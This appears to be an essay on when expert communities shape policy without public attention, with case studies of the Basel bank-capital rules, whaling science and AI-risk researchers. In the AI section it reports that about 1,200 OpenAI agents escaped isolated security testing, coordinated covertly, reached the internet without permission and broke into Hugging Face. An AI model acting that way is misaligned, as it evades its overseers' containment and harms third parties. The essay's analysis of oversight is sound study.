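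The regulators met in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which at the time represented the main financial centres. Under their 1988 accord, an international bank had to hold capital according to the formula

required capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent

Most loans to businesses had a weight of 100%, home mortgages 50% and loans to the governments of rich countries zero. A bank with 100 million in mortgages therefore needed 4 million in capital.

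These categories were crude. A bank had to hold the same amount of capital against a loan to a sound company as against a loan to a shaky one, so it could charge the shaky company more interest without holding more capital. The Committee tried to fix this in 2004 with its second accord, Basel II, which allowed large banks, with their supervisors' approval, to use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans.

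If a bank's model implies a weight of 15% for its mortgages, the bank now needs only 1.2 million of capital for the same 100 million of loans, or it can keep its 4 million and lend 333 million. If defaults then cost 2% of the amount lent, a bank that held the old minimum against 100 million of loans loses 2 million of its 4 million, while a bank that held the new minimum is insolvent.

The lower figure would be reasonable if the model were right. But banks had to fit their models to past records, and if house prices rose throughout those years, the records would contain few losses. Using a model can also make it seem accurate. When many banks lend more because their models show low risk, house prices rise, borrowers in difficulty can sell at a profit, and defaults fall further.

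Basel II was not solely to blame for the financial crisis of 2008, since European banks had only just begun to use it and the large American commercial banks had not yet switched. But a 1996 amendment, based on the same belief, had already let banks use their own models to set capital for the securities they traded, and some of the largest losses in the crisis were on such securities. In Britain, the regulator approved the mortgage lender Northern Rock's models in June 2007. Expecting to need less capital, the bank raised its dividend, and that September its depositors queued to withdraw their money. The regulator had clearly been looking at the wrong risk, because Northern Rock failed when it ran out of funding, and more capital might not have saved it.

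The regulators may have been mistaken, or the industry may have captured them. Large banks had pressed for the right to use their own models, and many people moved between regulators and banks during their careers. Leonard Seabrooke and his co-authors write that observers assume this "revolving door" is rampant in financial regulation, and they cite earlier work that treats capture as one result. But regulators also learn how banks work by hiring people from them. It can be hard to tell mistake from capture by looking at a rule, because a regulator might sign the same one after sincerely accepting a bad argument or in the hope of a job at a bank.

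The Committee's actions after the crisis suggest that error was at least part of the explanation. It raised capital requirements and added a minimum that did not depend on risk weights. A committee that the banks wholly controlled would have had little reason to do this. Still, it let banks keep using their models.

In a footnote to his 1992 essay, Haas warned that people who believe their shared understanding serves the collective good may still cause serious unintended consequences. As an example, he cited Stephen Van Evera's study of the "cult of the offensive", the belief before the First World War that the attacking side would have the advantage.

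Public attention might not have helped much with Basel II. House buyers and bank shareholders were benefiting from easy credit, and it is hard to imagine a popular campaign in 2004 for higher risk weights on mortgages. Other experts did see the problem. *An Academic Response to Basel II* (2001), by Jón Daníelsson and colleagues, warned that risk models underestimated the chance of many losses at once and that the proposals would make booms and busts worse. The Committee had published its drafts for comment, but critics could not make it respond.

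### Whale scientists before and after the public cared

Whale scientists lost to the whaling industry while the public was indifferent. They then had about a decade of influence before losing to environmental campaigners once the public began to care.

In the 1950s few people outside the industry cared about whales. Peterson mentions in a footnote to *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling* (1992) that the US Air Force helped Iceland track down and kill schools of orcas, and was still using whales for target practice in the mid-1960s. The International Whaling Commission, which began work in 1949, was meant to conserve whales and let the whaling industry develop in an orderly way, but it worked largely as a club of whaling nations.

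*The Effectiveness of the International Whaling Commission* (Andresen, 1993) describes how the commission got its first Antarctic quota. Three scientists settled on 16,000 "blue whale units" a year, little more than a guess. One of them recalled that the others liked the figure because it looked more reliable than 15,000 or 20,000.

The unit came from the whaling companies and measured oil. One blue whale counted the same as two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. Whalers could therefore fill the quota with 16,000 blue whales, 96,000 sei whales or any mixture, and it did not protect whichever species was in most danger. Crews also had to chase fewer animals if they filled it with blue whales.

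By the mid-1950s scientists were warning that the whales were declining, but the Commission did not reduce the quota. *Knowledge and Power in Global Environmental Activism* (Epstein, 2005) cites William Aron, a member of the Commission's Scientific Committee, who recalled that colleagues told him to tone down his recommendations because the Commission would ignore them. Scientists from some whaling countries also argued that the estimates were too uncertain to justify smaller catches. By 1965 the quota was down to 4,500 units, and the fleets could not find enough whales to fill even that.

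The events of this period support Culpepper's account better than Haas's. The scientists had an official committee and the public was paying little attention, but governments sided with the industry. The scientists also depended on the industry for their data and often for their jobs.

Their position improved when the industry shrank and the Commission brought in outside scientists. In 1967 it agreed for the first time on a quota below the scientists' estimate of the sustainable catch. In 1974 it began setting limits for each whale stock according to its condition. Peterson thinks the scientists shaped particular policies only in the late 1960s and early 1970s, while Epstein says the Commission regularly followed their advice from 1972 to 1978. Epstein also argues that public pressure helped them, because the Scientific Committee could present itself as the objective voice against an inflamed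 public, and it gained more independence from the governments.

The same public pressure then went beyond what the scientists supported. At the Stockholm conference of 1972, the United States proposed a halt to all commercial whaling. A year later, the Scientific Committee advised that a blanket ban had no scientific justification and recommended bans for particular species instead. Campaigners who had supported the committee against the whalers now treated it as an obstacle. They commissioned their own studies, and when a limited quota seemed likely, a new paper often appeared with reasons to think the species was in danger. Campaigners were now using scientific uncertainty to argue against whaling, as the whalers had earlier used it to defend it.

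Campaigners also recruited new members to the Commission, and environmental groups paid some of their fees. Membership rose from 17 countries in 1978 to 39 in 1983, and most of the new members had never hunted whales. A change to the whaling rules needed three-quarters of the votes, so if every member voted, blocking one took five countries in 1978 and ten in 1983. In 1982 the Scientific Committee was too divided to give clear advice, and the Commission voted to set all commercial quotas to zero from 1986.

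A country could still escape the ban by filing an objection, as Japan did. The United States threatened such countries with the loss of fishing rights in American waters and an embargo on their fish. In a 1984 deal, it agreed to hold off these penalties while Japan withdrew its objections, and it tolerated a catch of 400 sperm whales in each of the next two seasons. The Commission and its scientists had little part in setting that figure.

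By 1993 the Scientific Committee had worked out a new way to set safe quotas and estimated that there were more than 760,000 minke whales, but the Commission kept the ban. The committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned, writing that he could not justify speaking for a committee "held in such disregard by the body to which it is responsible".

Whether this was a failure depends on what the scientists were there to decide. *Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019) describes the Commission as "hijacked" by the environmental movement. Andresen likewise thinks the ban was mainly political, though he warns that as a Norwegian he may be biased. He quotes the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which said in 1982 that a global ban had no scientific justification and that any aesthetic or moral case for one seemed to fall outside the Commission's remit.

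A population model can estimate how many minke whales a fleet could kill each year without reducing the stock, but it can't settle whether killing them is cruel. A history of the negotiations published by FAO also records the practical worry that nobody could regulate commercial whaling effectively, given how badly earlier attempts had gone. A government could accept every figure from the Scientific Committee and still vote for the ban on either ground. The scientists had a much stronger complaint when opponents of whaling claimed that the science required the ban.

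Peterson argues that the scientists kept enough influence to rule out the heaviest catches in the 1940s and 1950s and the most protective proposals later. Some of the countries that wanted to hunt have since ignored the Commission or left it. Japan withdrew in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. When experts make policy while few people are watching, the values behind it will probably be open to challenge later, however good the experts' figures are.

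### Can people consent to a policy they haven't noticed?

The political theorist Robert Dahl called rule by those who know best "guardianship". In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he argued that nearly every important policy requires both moral and technical judgements, and that technical training doesn't make anyone better at the moral ones. The marine scientists in the treatment-plant example could tell officials that their country caused 70% of the damage, but they had no special knowledge of whether 100 million would do more good spent on a sewage plant or a hospital.

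The philosopher David Estlund raises an objection that applies even if the experts are right about everything. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he imagines telling an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which treatment would help a patient most, but she still needs the patient's permission. On this view, a good result does not by itself justify imposing a policy on people who had no say in it.

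The objection is harder to answer when a policy gets little public attention. A government could take voters' silence as a kind of permission if they knew about the policy, but silence from voters who never heard of it is no evidence of what they would accept.

*Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) calls it puzzling that many governments regulate their banks by international standards that a select group of foreign regulators designed behind closed doors. These governments choose to adopt the standards, sometimes to reassure foreign lenders, as Iran's central bank governor did. But because they had no influence over the regulators who wrote the standards, their citizens had none either, even indirectly.

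Defenders of expert policymaking can answer that elected politicians delegate to experts all the time and can take the power back. Paul Tucker, who spent thirty years at the Bank of England, has proposed conditions for when they should delegate. *Unelected Power* (2018), The American Interest's review of his book of the same name, describes him as an insider who cares as much about democratic principle as about results. Tucker would let legislators hand a task to an independent agency only if they can state its goal clearly enough to check whether the agency is meeting it, and only if the public's preferences about that goal are reasonably settled. The agency should not make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses. He also wants a body of experts outside the agency who can judge its work.

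The ozone agreements meet these conditions fairly well. Almost everyone wanted to avoid more skin cancer, scientists could measure chlorine and ozone, and elected governments signed the treaty and came back to revise it. The bank rules meet them less well. Risk weights that favoured mortgages over business loans affected who could borrow cheaply, which is a choice about who gains and who loses, even if it appeared in a technical annex. Whaling met Tucker's conditions until the public in many countries no longer agreed that the goal was a steady supply of whales.

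Delegation is also a weaker justification for a policy that nobody can reverse. The International Whaling Commission needs a three-quarters majority to lift its ban on commercial whaling, the same majority that once protected whalers by making a ban hard to pass.

The defence is persuasive for experts who advise ministers or work to a goal that a legislature has set. But it assumes that legislators will check what the experts do. Culpepper's work suggests that they often won't while voters aren't interested, because legislators get no reward for learning a dull subject. Their power to reverse a policy is worth little if they don't notice when they should use it.

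### Safeguards and how well they have worked

In 1961 the Whaling Commission sought outside review from a group of three scientists, later four, from countries that did not hunt whales in the Antarctic. Its own Scientific Committee had failed to agree on how far to cut the quota. The group produced specific figures, which the Commission did not follow at first. Andresen thinks the more precise advice probably helped lower quotas during the 1960s, though he gives at least as much weight to the shortage of whales. The group's member from the Food and Agriculture Organization also warned that his organisation would stop cooperating if whalers merely used the findings to deplete the whales more efficiently.

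The critics of Basel II could make no such threat. Outside review seems to work better when policymakers need something from the reviewers, such as their data or reputation.

Publishing experts' disagreements can lead a committee to present a doubtful judgement as unanimous, which is what publication is meant to prevent. In 1993 the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, agreed to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members then became less willing to disagree aloud with the chairman's proposals. A committee could avoid some of this by publishing a signed minority report and keeping the discussion private, so that members can try out an objection before deciding whether to defend it in public.

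Resignation is the most conspicuous form of dissent, but Hammond's did not end the whaling ban. It did leave a public record that the Commission had stopped following its own scientists, which helps anyone judging the Commission's claims.

Parliaments can draw attention to an issue without waiting for the public. West Germany's did this when its commission moved Hoechst to accept an eventual phase-out of CFCs. In the United States, regulators tested Basel II on 26 banks before adopting it. The results, published in 2005, showed that required capital would fall by 15.5% overall, and by 26% or more at half of the banks. The regulators postponed the rules and faced questions from members of Congress at hearings, and the revised plan limited how far required capital could fall. The trial probably did more than the hearings to change the plan, and it also gave legislators a number they could ask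 about without understanding the models.

American banks still failed in large numbers after 2008. The delay had kept one mistake out of their rules, but the rules still had others, including light requirements for highly rated mortgage-backed securities.

Another safeguard is a simple rule that still works if the experts' model is wrong. After the crisis, the Basel Committee added a leverage ratio, which requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, whatever their risk weights. The bank with 100 million in mortgages would have to hold 3 million, even if it needed only 1.2 million under its own model. *The Dog and the Frisbee*, by Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros (2012), examined about 100 large banks as they stood before the crisis and found that a simple ratio of capital to assets was a better predictor of which banks would fail than the ratio based on risk weights.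 However, the simple rule treats a safe loan like a risky one, which gives banks a reason to prefer the risky one. Regulators now use both ratios.

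## Do experts on AI risk form an epistemic community with access to officials?

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) come from computer science, philosophy, economics, law and sociology, and they disagree about which risks matter most. They fall into three loose, overlapping groups.

- Loss-of-control researchers fear that AI systems will become so capable that people can no longer correct or stop them. They usually call their field AI safety.
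- Present-harm researchers study damage that AI already does, for example when an employer relies on software that unfairly rejects some applicants. They often call their field AI ethics.
- Sceptics think that both groups exaggerate, or at least that forecasts of superhuman AI have outrun the evidence.

As a group, these people don't share the values, causal beliefs, tests of validity and policy aim that Haas required. Some of the loss-of-control researchers come close, though they disagree about how soon the danger will arrive and how drastically governments should respond.

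### A shared wish to prevent harm

Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) described safety and ethics researchers as using different methods to pursue similar goals. One blamed the distance between the groups partly on the difficulty of finding the right people on the other side. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that defining AI safety as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations tend to talk about their work. That definition would unite the two groups, putting someone who tests hiring software for bias in the same field as someone who tries to stop a system from copying itself onto other computers.

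People who all want to prevent harm can still disagree about what to do first. The Mediterranean governments all wanted a cleaner sea but disagreed about which pollutants to control. The AI safety community grew largely out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority. To a longtermist, even a 1% chance of human extinction may matter more than almost any injustice happening today. A researcher focused on present harms could accept the 1% estimate and still put today's victims first, and no measurement would settle their disagreement.

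### The argument about automated research

In September 2026, 22 researchers set out a causal belief that now dominates the discussion of losing control of AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems could take over the research and development (R&D) that produces new AI systems, and that years of progress might then take months or less. As people did less of the research, they would lose the opportunity and expertise to notice faults. The researchers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered the methods behind modern AI; Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

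Suppose AI systems do all the research, so that software twice as efficient gives a company twice as large a workforce. Progress speeds up only if the extra workers make up for the fact that good ideas get harder to find. Economists express this balance as a number, *r*, the returns to research effort. In a simple model, if one doubling of efficiency takes *T* months, the next takes

*T* × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

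months. When *r* is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If the first takes 12 months and *r* is 0.8, the second takes about 14 and progress fades. If *r* is 1.5, the second takes about 9.5 months, the third 7.6, and progress keeps accelerating.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. They acknowledge that many things might get in the way, including the need to test ideas by running experiments on expensive computers. The limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest AI systems, but nobody knows whether they must.

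This is a causal belief of the kind Haas had in mind, because others can measure and dispute its parts. The experts agree on the mechanism but not on the date. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028, but they say only that governments should take seriously the chance of full automation within a few years.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, makes much bolder forecasts. In the November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave probabilities of 35–65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

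Sceptics reject the substance of the group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, as well as its date. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called it a work of fiction, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. Malcolm Murray, who worked on an international report on AI safety, told the same reporters that real-world inertia would delay any complete change in society.

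Most AI specialists don't belong strongly to any of these camps. They understand the technology but have no settled view about its risks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that 77% thought catastrophic risks deserved to be taken seriously, but 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off.

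Present-harm researchers tend to look for causes in the companies and agencies that build and use AI more than in the goals a system might develop. A single event can support both accounts. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were supposed to complete security tests in isolation. They coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan and colleagues treat this as a small example of losing control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an attempt to record what AI researchers around the world agree on, says that researchers had predicted some of the year's prominent incidents and knew how to mitigate them, but market incentives were not enough to make companies do it. A present-harm researcher could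 also accept that explanation.

### Do they accept the same evidence?

AI researchers have plenty of tests but agree less about what the results mean than the imaginary lake specialists, who trusted a phosphorus reading once a second laboratory had repeated it. One of the best-known tests comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR rates tasks by how long they take a human expert, then finds the longest tasks that each AI system can usually complete. In *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, Second Thoughts complained that readers took the upward trend as proof that AI would replace most workers within five years, when it was better evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. By August 2026 the AI Futures group, which had built its model on the same measurements, was looking for alternatives. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026)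 explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody could tell how long the tasks a system can complete would have to be before a company could do without human programmers.

The group's forecasts have moved in both directions. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The next April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo had moved his estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, all three thought that an AI system able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Early American estimates of ozone loss also changed sharply within a few years. By publishing revisions that weakened their own argument, the forecasters behaved as Haas said experts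 should, but a minister who had planned around any one of these forecasts would have had to start again within months.

The November change came mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI.

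The gap between 12 and 1.9 shows why the choice of test matters. Some of the gap may be real, because a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to run. Some may come from people overrating the tool. METR (2026) had warned in May that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report was weak evidence, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting people to answer such questions in a well-calibrated way.

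Outsiders can't repeat the November assessment, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and METR discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Other researchers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, as governments trust a central bank's, and many of them did. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked why anyone had needed METR before believing what the companies had been saying for months. He still put the chance of a 2027 arrival somewhat below 50%.

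Researchers who study AI's present harms often want a different kind of evidence, drawn from studies of people. One participant in *Studying People to Study AI* said that AI safety had not yet accepted such studies as a necessary part of evaluation. A test of a model's medical knowledge can't show what happens when a tired nurse follows its advice. To learn that, someone has to observe the nurse. Neither method replaces the other, and a field that funds only one will have little advice to offer a health minister.

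### What they ask governments to do

Chan and colleagues ask governments to find out how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to limit its pace, and prepare for the consequences. They introduce most of the details with "should consider", so they could agree to examine a limit on the growth of capabilities without agreeing to impose one. Their most definite proposal is that companies report standard measures, such as the share of research contributions that AI produces, to governments and outside auditors.

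Others want much stronger measures now. Lifland's group calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, also wants a pause until researchers know much better how to control and secure the systems. A sceptic who thinks such systems are decades away has no reason to support either proposal, but might still want companies to disclose more.

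| Part of the definition | Among loss-of-control researchers | Across all three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Shared values | Mostly | Only in general terms |
| Shared causal beliefs | On the mechanism, not the timing | No |
| Shared tests of validity | Mostly, with disputes over what results mean | Partly |
| Common policy aim | More scrutiny of companies; divided over a pause | Perhaps more scrutiny |

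The American arms control specialists succeeded even though their factions agreed on little beyond the next step. For experts on AI risk, that step could be more scrutiny of AI companies, because it appeals both to people who expect disaster within a year and to people who want to find out whether they are wrong.

The *International AI Safety Report* shows how widely experts can agree when they leave policy aside. Bengio chairs it, and the senior advisers listed in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) include Hinton; Alondra Nelson and Vidushi Marda, who are better known for work on rights and present harms; and Arvind Narayanan, who doubts that AI will transform society as abruptly as Hinton fears. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD are represented on its advisory panel. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) state in *International AI Safety Report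 2025* that the panel gave only technical feedback and that the report endorses no particular policy. Its contributors have agreed on a body of evidence, with their disagreements noted, but they lack the common aim that would make them an epistemic community. Haas advised looking for names that recur, and at least four of the 22 people who wrote the September paper also worked on the report, so that smaller network is a better candidate.

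### Studies of AI safety as a community

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues have explicitly described the loss-of-control researchers as an epistemic community. Their 2024 ethnography, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, covered career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. According to a summary that CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre, posted for a talk by Ahmed, the community's members work across industry, universities and policy organisations, which guarantees them a continuing say in global debate about AI.

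Ahmed also criticises the community. According to the notes to the podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, she thinks it sustains itself by reproducing its own sense of urgency, much of it rooted in American fear of China. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws a milder lesson from her study. It warns that a small group with considerable influence on policy relies heavily on trust and reputation and may come to think alike, and it proposes a code that would make members publish their work and let outsiders test it.

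This research explains how the community forms its beliefs better than it shows whether officials adopted them. "Epistemic culture" refers to the habits by which a group produces knowledge, and a group can have a distinctive culture without having any influence. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about extinction escaped some of academia's faults by building their own institutions, but may have lost some of its strengths. One of those strengths is recognition. Haas's experts had standing in professions that ministers already respected, whereas a forecaster who publishes on a blog has to earn each official's respect separately.

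### Channels to officials

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023 and staffed them with specialists. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes technical expertise as one of their defining features. The American institute recruited Christiano, who had pioneered the use of people's ratings to train AI systems. The British one recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on having AI systems debate each other so that people can judge their answers. Haas expected new agencies like these to be receptive to experts.

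Experts can hold office in these institutes without making policy. Britain's, now called the AI Security Institute, can test a company's system and advise ministers about it, but neither institute is a regulator. By contrast, staff at the American EPA helped write the position the United States took into the ozone talks.

In Washington, the leaders above the specialists hold different views. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that President Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him but Trump did not. The scientists who advised Ronald Reagan on acid rain were in much the same position, because they had good access to officials but the president had made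 up his mind.

Experts have had a larger part in drafting rules in Brussels. The EU's AI Act of 2024 placed duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission's AI Office had independent experts, including Bengio, chair the groups that wrote a code of practice for meeting these duties. The Commission published the code in July 2025. A little over a year later, Bengio and his co-authors on the September paper complained that existing reporting rules either don't properly cover AI that companies use in their own research or don't specify what companies must measure.

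Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, an outside evaluator, test internal models and see private evidence about whether AI agents might cause harm deliberately. The companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over its conclusions. This arrangement gives METR's experts knowledge that perhaps no government scientist has, but it is not access in Haas's sense, because they are dealing with company executives rather than government officials. METR's work becomes a channel to government only if officials read the published version and act on it.

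### Has their advice changed a decision?

There is no known case in which these experts demonstrably changed a government's decision about AI. The European code comes closest, since experts wrote much of the text. But legislators had already decided to have a code and broadly what it was for, much as European leaders had settled on monetary union before they appointed the Delors Committee. To show that the experts mattered, a researcher would have to compare the drafts with what officials wanted beforehand and find a duty that the Commission had opposed or never thought of.

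Vice-President JD Vance appeared to refer to *AI 2027* in a May 2025 interview while discussing the AI race between the United States and China. That suggests the scenario reached a very senior official, though he seems to have taken from it a concern about competition that its authors were unlikely to want. The clearest case of persuasion so far is METR's effect on other experts, who changed their forecasts within days.

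### Who pays the experts?

The September paper has 22 authors, four of whom list an affiliation with OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. The three best known of them signed in a personal capacity, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). They still have salaries or shares that depend on the industry they want governments to watch. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Money also affects which experts get heard. A participant in *Studying People to Study AI* said that even at a conference meant for both fields, "the safety groups have money and presence".

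Critics can therefore argue that AI companies have too much influence over the field. The whale scientists who depended on the whaling industry learned to moderate their advice, and AI evaluators could have a similar reason to moderate theirs, since a company may not invite back an evaluator who embarrasses it. Experts employed by leading companies may also favour rules that their employers can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. Chan and colleagues acknowledge a version of this danger, in which a government uses badly designed controls to slow every company except one it favours.

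The experts' best reply is that they have published conclusions that the companies that gave them access would not have chosen. In May, METR judged that Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It also said that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration of research. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's staff had not expected to find a substantial speed-up.

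The claim that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before is weaker evidence of independence, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month and investors may be glad to hear such news. The criticisms of its risk reports are better evidence, because they suggest that the company should have been more cautious, which can't easily serve as advertising.

The redactions are harder to defend. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". Both reasons may be sincere, and a worried safety researcher would accept the second. But the redactions still let the company control what officials can learn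 from the experts it admits.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to accept outside auditors or supervisors. They point to the inspectors the United States stations at nuclear power plants and the federal agency that supervises national banks. An auditor with a legal right of entry would not need an invitation, and could show a minister evidence that was too sensitive to publish. But the auditor would need to know enough to challenge the company's researchers. Before 2008, bank supervisors had the right to examine banks' models and still approved many of them.

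## Could experts carry structural AI risks into policy without broad public concern?

An outside auditor can find faults in one AI company's systems, but some risks come from how many companies, systems and governments react to one another. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) noted that analysts usually divided AI risks into misuse, where someone uses AI to do harm, and accidents, where a system does something its makers didn't intend. Both categories focus on one person or system that could have behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that in many situations the danger would stay about the same if one person changed course, because everyone else would still be under the same pressure.

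Structural AI risk is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives, institutions or interactions, rather than from one faulty system or one malicious user. For example, AI might make it easier to find an enemy's hidden nuclear missiles. A government that wanted only to defend itself would then have a reason to strike early in a crisis, even if every AI system worked as intended. Competition can also make AI itself more dangerous. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car hit and killed a woman. The car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad compared with its rivals.

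Most accidents have some structural cause, so the category of structural risk has no sharp boundary. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that defining the category by how important the structural causes are would leave its boundaries vague.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that rival countries could still address such risks together, and cited the 1972 missile treaty and the Montreal Protocol as examples. Experts helped bring about both.

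### What voters worry about

Americans worry a lot about AI. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep it under human control.

Far fewer treat it as a priority when they vote. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues. In a Gallup poll reported in Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026), the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities.

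Even so, AI has more public salience than the ozone layer had in 1987. Ozone depletion came in the middle of a list of environmental problems, whereas AI came 11th on a list that included healthcare and immigration, just ahead of environment and climate policy. (Some of those 44% might not have thought of AI if Pew had asked an open question.)

Most of the harms people mention are personal or local. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* found in April 2026 that 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 56% thought it hurt job creation. The share of workers who fear that technology will make their own jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year to 27% (Saad 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their area, and 48% strongly oppose one (Jones 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*).

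None of these figures measures how many people know about structural risks. A voter who is angry about a data centre may never have heard that many banks rely on the same AI models. Awareness of that risk is probably very low, but this is a guess. Plenty of people do worry about the displacement of workers, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe counted among AI's possible structural effects. Public concern therefore varies a great deal from one structural risk to another.

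The incidents of 2026 seem to have affected officials' attention more clearly than voters'. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* had already found 63% of voters extremely or very worried in December 2025, seven months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The polls of October 2026 used different questions, so we can't tell from them how much the break-in added to that worry. The effect on officials is on record in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, which cites recent incidents as evidence that it is hard to control "both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics".

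On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord in which, according to the Associated Press, the companies promised to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. If it was meant to reassure people, it had not done so by the AP-NORC poll published nine days later, in which 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, though some of them may have answered before the signing. The promises also concern how each company runs itself, so a company could keep them all and still add to a risk that no single company controls.

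### Many banks, few models

Suppose ten banks each use a different AI model to judge loans, and each model has a 1% chance of failing badly in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least five of the banks suffer one in the same year is about 1 in 41 million. If all ten banks use the same model, the chance is 1%.

Each bank faces a 1% risk in both cases, so an inspector who visited the banks one at a time would see no difference. If one bank switched to another model, the other nine would still go wrong together. Real models are never fully independent, since developers train them on similar data, but sharing a single model still makes it more likely that the banks go wrong at the same time.

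The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* described this danger in April 2025. Banks and insurers might share a weakness in the models they use for their main decisions. Firms that trade with similar AI might also take similar positions and then react the same way in a crisis. Critics of the Basel II bank rules gave much the same warning in 2001, when the models were simpler.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published figures on how far financial firms depend on the same suppliers in their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), the three largest cloud providers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported, and the three largest model suppliers for 54%. The figures in Lewis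 Silkin (2024) were 73% and 44%. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the firms and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys, so some of the rise may not be real.

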